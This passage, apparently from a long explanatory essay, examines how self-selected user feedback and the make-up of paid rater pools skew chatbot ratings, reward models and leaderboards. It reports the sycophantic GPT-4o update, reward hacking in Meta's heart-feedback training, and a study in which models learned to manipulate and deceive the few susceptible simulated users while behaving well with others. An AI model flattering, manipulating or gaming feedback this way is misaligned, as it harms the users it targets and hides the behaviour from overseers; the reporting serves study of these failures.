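These are inferences from patterns in averages, because Li and Hitt could not observe what the same person would have thought of a book at a different time. Ratings can also fall because the same people become harsher. On Arena, Chen and colleagues found that individual voters became harsher towards models that had not changed.

The second stage, in which buyers decide whether to post, produces a different distortion. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2007), in *Why do Online Product Reviews have a J-shaped Distribution?*, collected about 4.25 million Amazon reviews of books, DVDs and videos. Between 72% and 78% of the ratings in each category were four or five stars. A graph of the ratings looks like a J, with a small peak at one star, a dip in the middle and a tall peak at five. Even products that averaged three stars had few three-star reviews. Their averages combined high ratings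 from people who loved the product and low ratings from people who hated it.

To test whether tastes really are this polarised, Hu and colleagues ran an experiment in which everyone had to rate a randomly selected product. The ratings formed a single hump around the middle, and their average was significantly lower than the same product's average on Amazon. They conclude that two kinds of self-selection create the J. People mostly buy things they expect to like, which raises the average, and buyers with moderate opinions mostly don't bother to post, which leaves few ratings in the middle. We can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed, because it removed both at once: participants hadn't chosen to buy the product, and they had to rate it.

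The second effect doesn't always change the average. If delighted and furious customers are equally common and equally likely to post, the correlation in Meng's formula is zero and the average is correct. But an estimate of how many customers had strong feelings, based on the same reviews, would be far too high. This problem is harder to notice with a thumbs button, because there is no middle rating that could look unusually empty.

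The direction of the bias varies between settings. *Customer Motivation and Response Bias in Online Reviews* (2020) found that hotel guests were more motivated to post extreme and negative ratings, though less so if they were used to posting reviews. People may also change what they say. *The Platform Matters* compared hotel guests' survey answers with their public reviews. It found that the guests who posted on TripAdvisor were relatively representative, but that those who had been negative in the survey posted more positive ratings in public. Meng's formula doesn't cover this second problem, because it assumes that people's recorded opinions are their real ones.

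Chatbot feedback has both stages too. People who dislike an assistant tend to switch to another or stop using it, so even a perfect survey of its current users would miss them. That survey would be fine for a developer that wants to please its current users, but misleading for one that wants to know what the public would think.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs signal

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong in a chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided this was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

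OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called this explanation "relatively thin" and much preferred the longer one published on 2 May.

In the second account, OpenAI described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including the new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI also thought that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse in some cases.

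Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company's standard tests looked fine, although none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on the test results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

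The two accounts don't establish that an enthusiastic few outvoted everyone else, as in the thumbs example. Neither reports what share of users click a thumb or how those users differ from the rest. The A/B test also drew on more than clicks. OpenAI says that such tests look at side-by-side preferences and at how people use the product, and usage data includes people who never click a thumb. If those measures also looked good (OpenAI gives no breakdown), self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

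At least two other explanations are plausible. Most users may enjoy flattery, in which case a representative sample would have led to the same mistake. Or the same person may like an agreeable answer today and regret the advice in a month, which is roughly what OpenAI's first account suggests. These explanations call for different remedies. Surveying a random sample of users straight after each answer would help if the people who clicked were unusual, but not if most users prefer flattery in the moment. To detect later regret, the developer would have to ask the same users again. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

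OpenAI also said that it might add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which users interested in giving feedback try a model before its release. This could introduce more self-selection. Such volunteers are useful for finding faults. As OpenAI says, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. If 50 volunteers report that a model praises terrible business plans, it doesn't matter much that they are unusual, because anyone can check the answers. But volunteers are a poor guide to what share of ordinary users would like the model, for the same reason that an author's fans are a poor guide to a book's eventual rating.

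### Training on reactions

Self-selection makes a survey's estimate wrong, and in training it changes what the model does. For example, in the heart experiment by Han and colleagues at Meta, the reward model counted every message without a heart as a zero, so it learned to predict the chance that a user would both like an answer and press the heart, rather than just the chance that the user would like it.

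Suppose that 60% of users like plain answers and 40% like gushing ones. If one in 1,000 of the first group gives a heart to an answer they like, and three in 1,000 of the second group do, then plain answers get 6 hearts per 10,000 messages and gushing ones get 12. Even a reward model that predicts hearts accurately will score gushing answers twice as high, and training a model on those scores will push it towards the style that fewer users like. These numbers are invented, and Meta did not publish a comparison between people who give hearts and people who don't.

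The 28% rise in hearts in Meta's live test amounts to roughly three extra hearts in every 10,000 messages. We can't tell from the count alone whether they reflect a small improvement that everybody noticed or a change that appealed strongly to a few frequent clickers. Han and colleagues also warned that optimising for hearts led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in ways its developers didn't intend.

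Votes on forums, which some developers use as training data, raise a similar question. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, analysed 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, comparing each only with other answers to the same question. Answers with more votes tended to be more emotional and more memorably phrased, and showed a weak tendency to contain less explicit reasoning. Readers may prefer such answers, or readers who are moved by an answer may be more likely to vote than those who only learn from it. The study did not look at who voted, so its results fit either explanation.

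A model that can tell its users apart can also behave differently towards the few whose feedback is easiest to win. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive when that earned better ratings. In one set of experiments, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, and the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest.

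This makes the problem hard to see in averages. A developer who read a random sample of 100 conversations would expect to find about two with susceptible users, and would have about a 13% chance of finding none. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using another language model to filter out bad answers. Both helped in some settings, but in others they backfired, sometimes by teaching the model subtler forms of manipulation.

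The researchers simulated the users in these experiments and designed some of them to be susceptible, so the results show what this kind of training can do, but not how often it does so in real products. The failure also differs from the one in the thumbs example, where a few people's feedback determined how the model treated everyone. In these experiments, a representative survey of users might accurately show that the model treated nearly all of them well.

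### How much enthusiasm should count

So far, strong feelings have appeared only as a reason why some people respond and others don't, but they can also matter in their own right. A loud response from users can be excellent evidence of how much people care about something, even when it is poor evidence of how many prefer it.

GPT-4o later provided an example. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched the model's successor, GPT-5. Many users protested, and some wrote about GPT-4o as a friend they had lost. Within days OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

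Anyone who had estimated GPT-4o's share of users from the volume of complaints in August would have guessed far too high. But the 0.1% figure doesn't show that the protest was insincere or that OpenAI was wrong to listen. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people. The figure probably also understates the model's appeal, because users of the free version could no longer select it and others may have got used to its replacement.

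There is a good case for giving such complaints more weight than their numbers alone would justify. Suppose a redesign makes an assistant slightly nicer for 99% of its users and unusable for the 1% who are blind and rely on screen readers. A majority vote would approve it, but most people would call that the wrong decision, because a small benefit to each of the 99% doesn't make up for what the others lose. A flood of angry feedback from those few users would show how badly the redesign affects them. A representative yes-or-no poll wouldn't record this, and correcting the feedback so that everyone counts equally would remove it.

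Clicks are a poor measure of how strongly people feel. Clicking takes almost no effort, so it also reflects habit and spare time, and some people never notice the buttons. A person who clicks 50 times a day doesn't necessarily care 50 times as much as one who clicks once. People who have been badly let down may leave instead of clicking. If feedback from strongly attached users gets extra weight, a developer that trains on it has an incentive to build models that people become attached to, whether or not the attachment is good for them.

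A developer that wants to account for how strongly users feel can ask a random sample of them which version they prefer and how much they would mind losing it. It can then decide openly how to weigh a mild preference held by many users against a strong one held by a few. If it relies on thumbs data instead, how readily different people click determines that weighting.

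## How the make-up of a paid rater pool affects the ratings

Paying people to rate answers removes much of the self-selection that distorts thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because a paid rater who accepts a task has to pick the better answer in every pair, including the dull ones. But a developer or its contractor decides whom to hire, and many workers decide how much rating to do. If those decisions favour people with unusual tastes, the combined ratings lean towards those tastes even when raters complete every comparison in their tasks.

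### Who the raters were

One of the best-documented rater pools is the group of about 40 contractors OpenAI hired for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Nineteen of them answered a voluntary survey. The published percentages imply that 18 gave a nationality: four were Filipino, four were Bangladeshi, three were American, and one each came from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and 17 had a university degree.

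*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what developers disclose, slightly misreports these figures. It places 53% of the contractors in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. In the original survey, 53% of respondents described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian and 17% had American nationality, but neither figure shows where they lived. More than half of the contractors didn't answer the survey, so the true mix could be quite different.

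OpenAI did not try to make this group representative. It screened candidates for agreement with its researchers and for skill with sensitive material. Ouyang and colleagues say that the company could not legally hire contractors on demographic criteria, so it asked candidates which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to identify, and took the answers into account. The make-up of the pool can also change from one model to the next, even at the same company. Two years earlier, OpenAI had used a different pool to train models that summarise text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the 21 labelers who answered a similar survey were more likely to be White and American than those in the later group.

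Anthropic's early raters on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, were all from the United States. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that the company looked for its most prolific workers and found that roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers judged these workers by the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and kept a list of "select" workers for the rest of the project. They also hired some people on Upwork.

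Of the 28 select workers who answered a demographic survey, 19 were White, three Asian, one Black and one Hispanic. None was 55 or older. Of the 115 workers from the general pool who answered, 82% were White. The two groups total 143, the number of people Chiang and colleagues list for Anthropic's dataset, so that figure probably counts survey respondents rather than everyone who contributed. People also contributed vastly different numbers of conversations, which the average of nearly 2,400 per person doesn't show.

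The method of payment increased those differences. Mechanical Turk paid by the task and Upwork by the hour. Anthropic's select list had similar numbers of workers from each site, but the Mechanical Turk workers opted into more tasks, worked faster and usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons. The payment method therefore affected whose preferences the model learned.

### What developers disclose now

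Outsiders know much less about more recent pools. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information from OpenAI about its annotators for GPT-4 or later work. InstructGPT's limited table of 19 volunteers remains the main public evidence about who shaped the early versions of the method behind ChatGPT.

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of data workers in Kenya on their demographics, working conditions, exposure to graphic content and relationships with large technology companies. The researchers reached the workers through a messaging channel run by a local workers' collective. Surveying workers directly is a sensible way to learn about working conditions that companies don't report, but self-selection could skew the answers. A survey of this kind also can't establish what share of any particular model's training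 data came from Kenya.

A more useful disclosure would include how many comparisons each person supplied. A company could truthfully report that it hired 1,000 people in 50 countries even if a few dozen of them did most of the comparisons.

### When a few raters supply most of the comparisons

Suppose 100 raters compare answers in two styles, A and B. Twenty of them work nearly full-time, supply 80% of the comparisons, and choose A 40% of the time. The other 80 choose A 60% of the time.

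| Group | Share of raters | Share of comparisons | Chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 heavy contributors | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| 80 light contributors | 80% | 20% | 60% |

Suppose 20% of raters make 80% of the comparisons and choose style A over style B 40% of the time, while the other raters choose A 60% of the time. If each person counts equally, A gets 56% (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 60%). If each comparison counts equally, A gets 44% (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60%). On a leaderboard's scale, that moves A from about 42 points ahead of B to about 42 points behind. A reward model fitted in the usual way counts comparisons, so it will score A about 0.24 below B, and training against it will push the language model towards B, the style that most raters like less.

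The heavy contributors also make the pool effectively smaller. If there are 10,000 comparisons, each heavy contributor supplies 400 and each light one 25. Survey statisticians measure the effect of such unequal weights by dividing the square of the total by the sum of each rater's squared contribution, which here gives about 31. When people's lasting tastes cause most of the variation, the 100 raters tell a developer about as much as 31 equally active ones would. By the same arithmetic, if 20 people supplied 80% of the data in Anthropic's early pool, the pool was equivalent to at most about 31 equally active raters, no matter how many others contributed.

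Heavy contributors skew the ratings only if their tastes differ from those of light contributors, and nobody has published data that would show whether they did at OpenAI or Anthropic. There are reasons to expect some difference. People who rate answers all day see thousands of similar replies and may tire of phrases that an ordinary user would find charming. They also have a financial reason to favour whatever they can judge quickly. Bai and colleagues note that, because they discouraged repetition, workers who had done the task many times may have drifted towards more esoteric conversations.

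There are also reasons to let heavy contributors count more. They have had practice, and Anthropic kept them because their conversations were good. Counting each person equally would give someone who rushed through three comparisons as much influence as someone who worked carefully for months. But for questions of fact, the natural solution is to weight people by how often they are right, which may have little to do with how much work they do. It's hard to see why having more free time should give one person 16 times another's influence on questions of taste.

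A developer that keeps worker identifiers can calculate the total both ways, and if the results agree, it needn't worry about this problem. It can also limit how much any one person contributes. OpenAI limited customers' prompts this way in the InstructGPT project, taking no more than about 200 from each customer.

### What a reward model learns when it can't see the rater

A standard reward model receives no information about the people whose choices it learns from. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on a mixed group ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. (Borda was an eighteenth-century French mathematician who proposed a similar method for elections.)

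Suppose raters rank a blunt, a balanced and a vague answer to a question about leaving a job. Sixty per cent prefer them in that order. The other 40% like the balanced answer best, then the vague one, and dislike the blunt one most.

| Answer | Against blunt | Against balanced | Against vague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Balanced | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

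The blunt answer would beat each of the others 60 to 40 in a two-way vote. But the balanced answer has a higher average win rate, because everybody prefers it to the vague one, and the reward model gives it the highest score.

This follows from how the fit works. Suppose raters compare every pair equally often, and write u for an answer's score. At the best-fitting scores, each answer a satisfies

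sum over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b)))) = sum over b of P(a preferred to b)

The left side is the number of wins the formula predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. If the two differed, moving a's score up or down would improve the fit. A higher score always means more predicted wins against the whole field, so answers with higher scores must also have more actual wins. The theorem applies to unlimited data and still holds when training includes a small penalty to keep scores from growing too large.

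Under this voting rule, the share of supporters an answer needs to win can differ from one half. In the example, the blunt answer wins only if its supporters make up more than two thirds of the raters, so an increase from 60% to 70% would change the result even though they were already a majority. The result also depends on which other answers the developer included. Without the vague answer, which no rater likes best, the blunt one would have won.

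Some people would defend the outcome because the balanced answer is nobody's last choice, while 40% of raters like the blunt one least. A developer that wants a product most people can live with may prefer a rule that rewards broad acceptability. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that every training objective of this kind implies some rule for collective decisions, so a developer uses one even if it never thinks about voting rules.

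Raters who understood the rule could exploit it. If the blunt answer's supporters pretended to prefer the vague answer to the balanced one, the balanced answer's average would fall to 40% and the blunt answer would win. Paid workers who never see the effect of their choices have little reason to do this.

Siththaranjan and colleagues are more concerned about people with a lot at stake. In their example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. When the company asks whether answers should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, most say no, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and each loses 1 unit of benefit when the grant is mentioned, while each of the other 20% gains 50. Mentioning the grant would benefit users by 9.2 units on average,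 but 80% would vote against it.

This example combines two problems. The first is that low-income students may be a smaller share of the customers than of all applicants, which better sampling would correct. The second is that they could be a minority of all applicants too, and comparisons don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ordering by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also find that the reward model does rank the answers by average benefit if the unrecorded differences affect every answer in the same way and are not too oddly distributed.

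"Distributional Preference Learning" proposes having the reward model return a range of likely scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people judge the answer differently for some unrecorded reason. The paper tests this on Anthropic's data, where some workers had chosen the more helpful answer and others had judged harmfulness, without telling the model which was which. In one version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two sets were combined, so the method detected the mixture. But the hidden factor in that test was the workers' instructions, and a wide range doesn't show whether instructions, culture or carelessness caused it.

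The comparison with elections has limits. An election has a few fixed candidates, while a chatbot can write an almost endless variety of answers and changes as the developer collects more data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits Dai and Fleisig with pointing out this difference. In a real dataset, most answers are never compared with most of the others, so the reward model has to estimate how they would fare from similar answers. The theorem doesn't cover errors in those estimates.

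### How far groups of raters differ

The mix of raters affects the combined rating only if different kinds of people give different ratings. Several research teams have collected ratings along with details about the raters to measure these differences.

DICES is a set of deliberately provocative conversations between people and a chatbot. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 American raters judge all 350 conversations in the more detailed part of the set, then removed 19 raters for poor work. The remaining 104 had answered up to 16 questions about each conversation, and a rater who answered "yes" to any of them was counted as judging the conversation unsafe. The researchers aimed for similar numbers of raters from several ethnic and age groups rather than matching the US population, because a representative sample of 100 would include too few people from small groups.

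In one conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called the conversation unsafe, but only 36% of the 25 White raters did. At these rates, in a pool of only these two groups, a majority would call it unsafe only if White raters made up less than about 59% of the pool.

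The gap is unlikely to come from a difference in age. Eighteen of the White raters and five of the Black raters belonged to Generation X or older, and across the whole pool older raters were more likely to call this conversation unsafe. But the researchers chose the example to illustrate disagreement. The groups are also small, so the votes on this one conversation are compatible with a true gap of 10 points or of 60.

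Homan and colleagues analysed the full data, covering 1,340 conversations and 252 raters from the United States and India, with a statistical model that allows for lasting differences between individuals as well as between conversations. According to *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2024), safety ratings did not differ substantially by ethnicity alone or by gender alone, but they did differ between combinations of the two, with South Asian and East Asian women standing out. Some of these combined groups are very small, however. The 104 raters in the detailed DICES data included seven Black men and four multiracial women, so one unusual person can noticeably change a group's average.

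*GRASP* tests whether a group difference is more than chance. It divides the agreement among members of a group by their agreement with everyone else. A result of 1 means belonging to the group makes no difference, and a higher result means its members share a distinctive view. It then shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters many times to see how often random groups produce equally extreme levels of agreement. Applied to DICES and to a set of social media comments rated by over 4,000 people from eight world regions, the method showed that some groups had distinctive views, depending on the task.

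The POPQUORN dataset, from *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), has far more raters than DICES and covers ordinary language tasks. It contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 people, recruited to match the US population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 of them rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White raters did. People aged 60–64 scored comments about 0.31 points higher than those aged 18–25. Scores hardly differed between men and women (0.02 points) or between people with and without degrees.

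These differences would have a modest effect on an average. Replacing half of an all-White pool with Black raters would raise the mean score by about 0.14 points on the five-point scale. The effect may be smaller for ordinary comments, because Pei and Jurgens chose mostly borderline ones, where they expected a rater's background to matter most. Their model accounts for differences between comments but not for lasting differences between individual raters, so it probably overstates how certain the group differences are.

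Pei and Jurgens also compared each group's average ratings with the scores that earlier raters had given the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, so they infer that the earlier raters were probably mostly White. They may be right, but the evidence is weak because each comment had fewer than nine ratings on average, and in a representative US sample most of those come from White raters. An average of several White raters' scores is less noisy than an average of one or two scores from another group, so it would correlate better with the earlier scores even if the groups had identical views.

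Participants' backgrounds were also related to how well they did on a factual task. 459 people answered questions by highlighting words in a passage, and were scored from 0 to 1 on how much their highlighting overlapped with an official answer. Those with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than those who had only finished high school, and people aged 50–54 scored 0.12 higher than the youngest group. However, when the researchers checked 50 imperfect cases by hand, they found eight in which the participants were right and the official answer was wrong.

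In *Whose Preferences?*, a 2024 study of fairness, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues asked people how a moderator should treat two comments that mention different social groups. The answers varied with the raters' race, age, politics, education and LGBTQ+ identity, and classifiers trained on different groups' answers also differed. Combining the groups' classifiers with equal weight worked better across various kinds of people than training one classifier that gave every annotation equal weight.

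### Rankings from different samples

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to showing how the choice of raters affects a ranking of chatbots. It covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person filled in a survey about themselves and then held up to six conversations. In each conversation, they wrote the opening message, saw answers from up to four of 21 models, and rated each answer with a slider. The sample includes groups of about 300 people each from the UK and the US, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The full sample is still whiter, more Western and more educated than the world population, and everybody in it speaks English.

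The rankings changed depending on who was sampled. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. These are the largest differences among many combinations of models and regions, so chance has probably exaggerated them. Kirk and colleagues show that rankings from small groups are noisy, with the top ten models almost interchangeable in random samples of 100 participants.

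Model rankings also depended on the topic. Zephyr, a small open model, did well when Kirk and colleagues asked people to raise something controversial, but not when people could discuss anything. Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Because people chose different topics, regional differences in rankings can reflect what people asked about as well as how they judged the answers.

Kirk and colleagues then asked how much these choices would matter to users. They drew random samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, let each sample pick its favourite model, and measured how much the wider population liked the pick. Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that this population liked less. Samples of only American men made worse choices for the US population than mixed samples of the same size.

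For the US population as a whole, samples of 100 White participants seemed to make slightly better choices than representative samples of 100, but those choices left non-White participants worse off. One possible reason is that a more uniform sample gives less noisy results, and those results suit the majority. A developer that looked only at average satisfaction would see an improvement and miss that non-White participants were worse off.

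A perfect sample would have identified the most popular model more reliably, but it could not have found one that suited everyone. The most popular model in the US had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the four or so answers on the screen. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the same participants' profiles and ratings to study another approach, fine-tuning models for individuals. HUMAINE, a later project, keeps a common ranking but reweights participants to match a population.

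### Individuals differ more than groups

The evidence suggests that a rater's demographic group does not largely determine their ratings, although these studies could give that impression. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict how individual raters would label toxic comments. Adding information about the raters' demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that an individual resembles the average of their group.

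Some of the same researchers later reached a similar conclusion with large language models. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues trained models on five tasks and found that demographic details helped mostly because they let the models identify particular raters and learn their habits. The models learned little about how demographic groups rate.

A rough calculation shows how this fits with POPQUORN. Suppose ratings of a comment typically vary by about 1 point from person to person, and the pool is half Black and half White. If the two groups' averages differ by 0.29 points, race accounts for only about 2% of the variation. In a random pair with one rater from each group, the Black rater's underlying score would be higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. But in a large average, the individual differences cancel out and the 0.29-point gap remains.

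So demographic information can be nearly useless for predicting one person's rating and still matter for the aggregate rating. It matters more when the decision is close. A shift of 0.14 points can change the label of a borderline comment, but not of one that nearly everyone finds vile.

Much disagreement between raters has no obvious link to demographics. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, examined datasets in which several people had compared the same answers, and found diverging preferences in more than 30% of examples. Most cases came from the task or the style of the answers. A prompt might be too vague to show what the user wanted, or one rater might like a long, thorough reply while another wanted two sentences. Some disagreement also arises because the same person can choose differently on another day.

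A preference for long answers is still a trait of the rater, so the make-up of the pool matters for these disagreements too. But they suggest that age, sex and ethnicity may be the wrong traits to balance. A pool could match the census on all three and still have too many people who like bullet points. People who use chatbots at work every day may also judge differently from people who have never tried one. In PRISM, only 7% of participants used language models every day and 10% were not familiar with them, a mix that would be quite unusual among the users of a coding assistant today.

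Ratings of some qualities seem to depend less on who the raters are. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how important it is for a model to be factual, fluent or helpful, and the average answers were between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little spread. The average was only 54 for whether a model should reflect the participant's own values, and the answers varied widely. A developer therefore probably needs a more varied pool to judge an answer about abortion than one about spreadsheets. However, people who agree that accuracy matters may still fail to recognise it, as fact-checks of PRISM conversations have shown.

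Expertise can matter more than demographics or taste. In DICES, a safety specialist's label differed from the majority label of the 104 raters in 34% of the conversations. The specialist chose unsafe and the majority chose safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The specialists came from the team that writes the rating guidelines, so they may have been applying a stricter rule rather than noticing dangers that others missed.

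### Whether raters' traits reach the trained model

Differences between raters matter for users only if they carry over into the trained model. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of this with OpinionQA, which compares models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Models trained only to predict text answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback answered more like liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans.

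The InstructGPT raters partly match the people whose views the model moved towards. Nearly all the raters who answered the survey had degrees, which fits the shift towards educated opinion. But only three of the 18 who gave a nationality were American, so they could hardly have passed on the views of wealthy American liberals directly. OpenAI's researchers also wrote the instructions, chose the raters partly for agreeing with them, and decided what other text to train on. Any of these choices could have shifted the model's answers, and OpinionQA can't separate their effects.

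Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later raised doubts about the measurement in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They gave 43 models questions from a US census survey, and many models favoured answers in particular positions or with particular letters, such as "A". When the researchers shuffled the options to correct for this, the answers became close to random. A model that answers at random will seem to represent whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions, so some of the apparent resemblance between models and groups may have nothing to do with raters.

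By early 2024, readers had noticed that ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than most people do. Alex Hern, a journalist at the *Guardian*, suggested that the habit came from raters in African countries such as Nigeria, where the word is more common in business English. In his theory, these raters rewarded answers that sounded like good formal English to them, and the model spread their usage around the world.

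The theory is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. Of the 18 InstructGPT raters who stated a nationality, only one was African, a Zimbabwean. Later pools could have been very different, but OpenAI has not described them. *TIME* reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled abusive text for OpenAI, but they were helping to build a filter, not choosing the better of two answers.

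Two studies by Juzek and Ward suggest that human feedback may contribute to the overuse of certain words even if African English does not. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, they found no evidence that the training text or the design of the models explained the overuse, and comparisons between models were consistent with a role for human feedback. However, participants in a small online experiment seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they imitated the rating process and found that people tended to prefer versions of a text containing certain overused words. A mild liking for impressive vocabulary, shared by raters in many countries, could lead to the same overuse once training had amplified it.

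Researchers can test directly how raters affect a model by training copies of it on different people's choices and comparing the results. Researchers at Stanford did this on a small scale with the PRISM dataset. For each of four countries (the US, the UK, Chile and Mexico), they took about 600 pairs of answers rated by participants from that country and used them to train a copy of a small language model with Direct Preference Optimization. They included only conversations in which participants could talk about anything, leaving out those in which participants had been asked to discuss values or controversial topics. They then used questions from international surveys to test whether each copy had picked up opinions common in its raters' country.

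The experiment found no clear evidence that training a copy of the model on one country's ratings moved it toward that country's opinions. The American and British copies matched their own countries' opinions slightly better than those of the other countries, and the Chilean and Mexican copies matched theirs slightly worse, but all four differences could have been due to chance. All four copies were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, which suggests that the original model's training mattered more than the new ratings.

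The two copies differed slightly in style. The American copy used more colons and the British copy more question marks, but only three of 22 such features differed reliably. A program used to tell the copies' writing apart was right 53% of the time, about the same as chance. Even these small differences may not come from the raters' preferences, since participants in each country also wrote their own prompts.

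This result makes it less likely that a few hundred harmless choices can make a model reflect a country's politics. It is weak evidence about commercial training, which uses much larger models, far more comparisons and many conversations about contested subjects. A developer with worker identifiers could run a much stronger test. It could divide its raters into two groups with different backgrounds, train a copy of the same model on each group's choices, and ask new users which version they prefer. It should also train two copies on the choices of randomly divided groups, because any two training runs produce slightly different models even when the groups of raters are similar.

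## Who votes on public leaderboards, and how the voters change

Outsiders don't know the age, country or education of the voters behind Arena's rankings, whereas a company that pays people to rate answers can ask them. The recent data that Moondra and colleagues analysed doesn't identify voters, but it includes the time, language and type of task for each vote. Any description of the voters is therefore a guess based on what they typed and when.

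### Arena's voters and their prompts

The older public log, which runs to August 2024, gives some idea of how many people vote. Chen and colleagues counted about 492,000 scrambled network addresses behind 1.8 million votes, an average of fewer than four votes per address. In the part of the log they analysed most closely, the most active 1% of addresses accounted for 22% of the votes, and 57% of the votes were on English prompts. Arena's votes come from a much wider group than the ratings in Anthropic's early pool.

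The prompts suggest that this group is still unusual. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software, which the researchers take to mean that software developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented. They are probably right, though students also ask for code, and one programmer who votes often can add many such prompts.

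Other prompts look more like tests than ordinary use. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" came up 205 times with small changes in wording. More than 1,000 prompts contained only a greeting, such as "hi there". Replies to a greeting can hardly differ much, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 73% across all votes. Jung and colleagues suspect that many of these choices were arbitrary. Some voters may have liked one model's friendlier tone.

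### Taste and choice of prompts

Voters influence a ranking through their taste in answers and through the prompts they write, so a change in prompts can change the ranking even if everyone has the same taste. Suppose all voters prefer model A to model B on 70% of coding prompts but only 45% of other prompts. If 30% of prompts are about code, A wins 52.5% of the votes and leads by about 17 Elo points. If only 10% are about code, A wins 47.5% and trails by the same amount.

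Real rankings vary with the topic. Jung and colleagues found that minimax-m1, a Chinese model, ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30, a record far too good to be luck. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. That category was the most unusual of the 53, so chance may have exaggerated the difference. In several other categories, including home maintenance, the models ranked in nearly the same order as they did overall.

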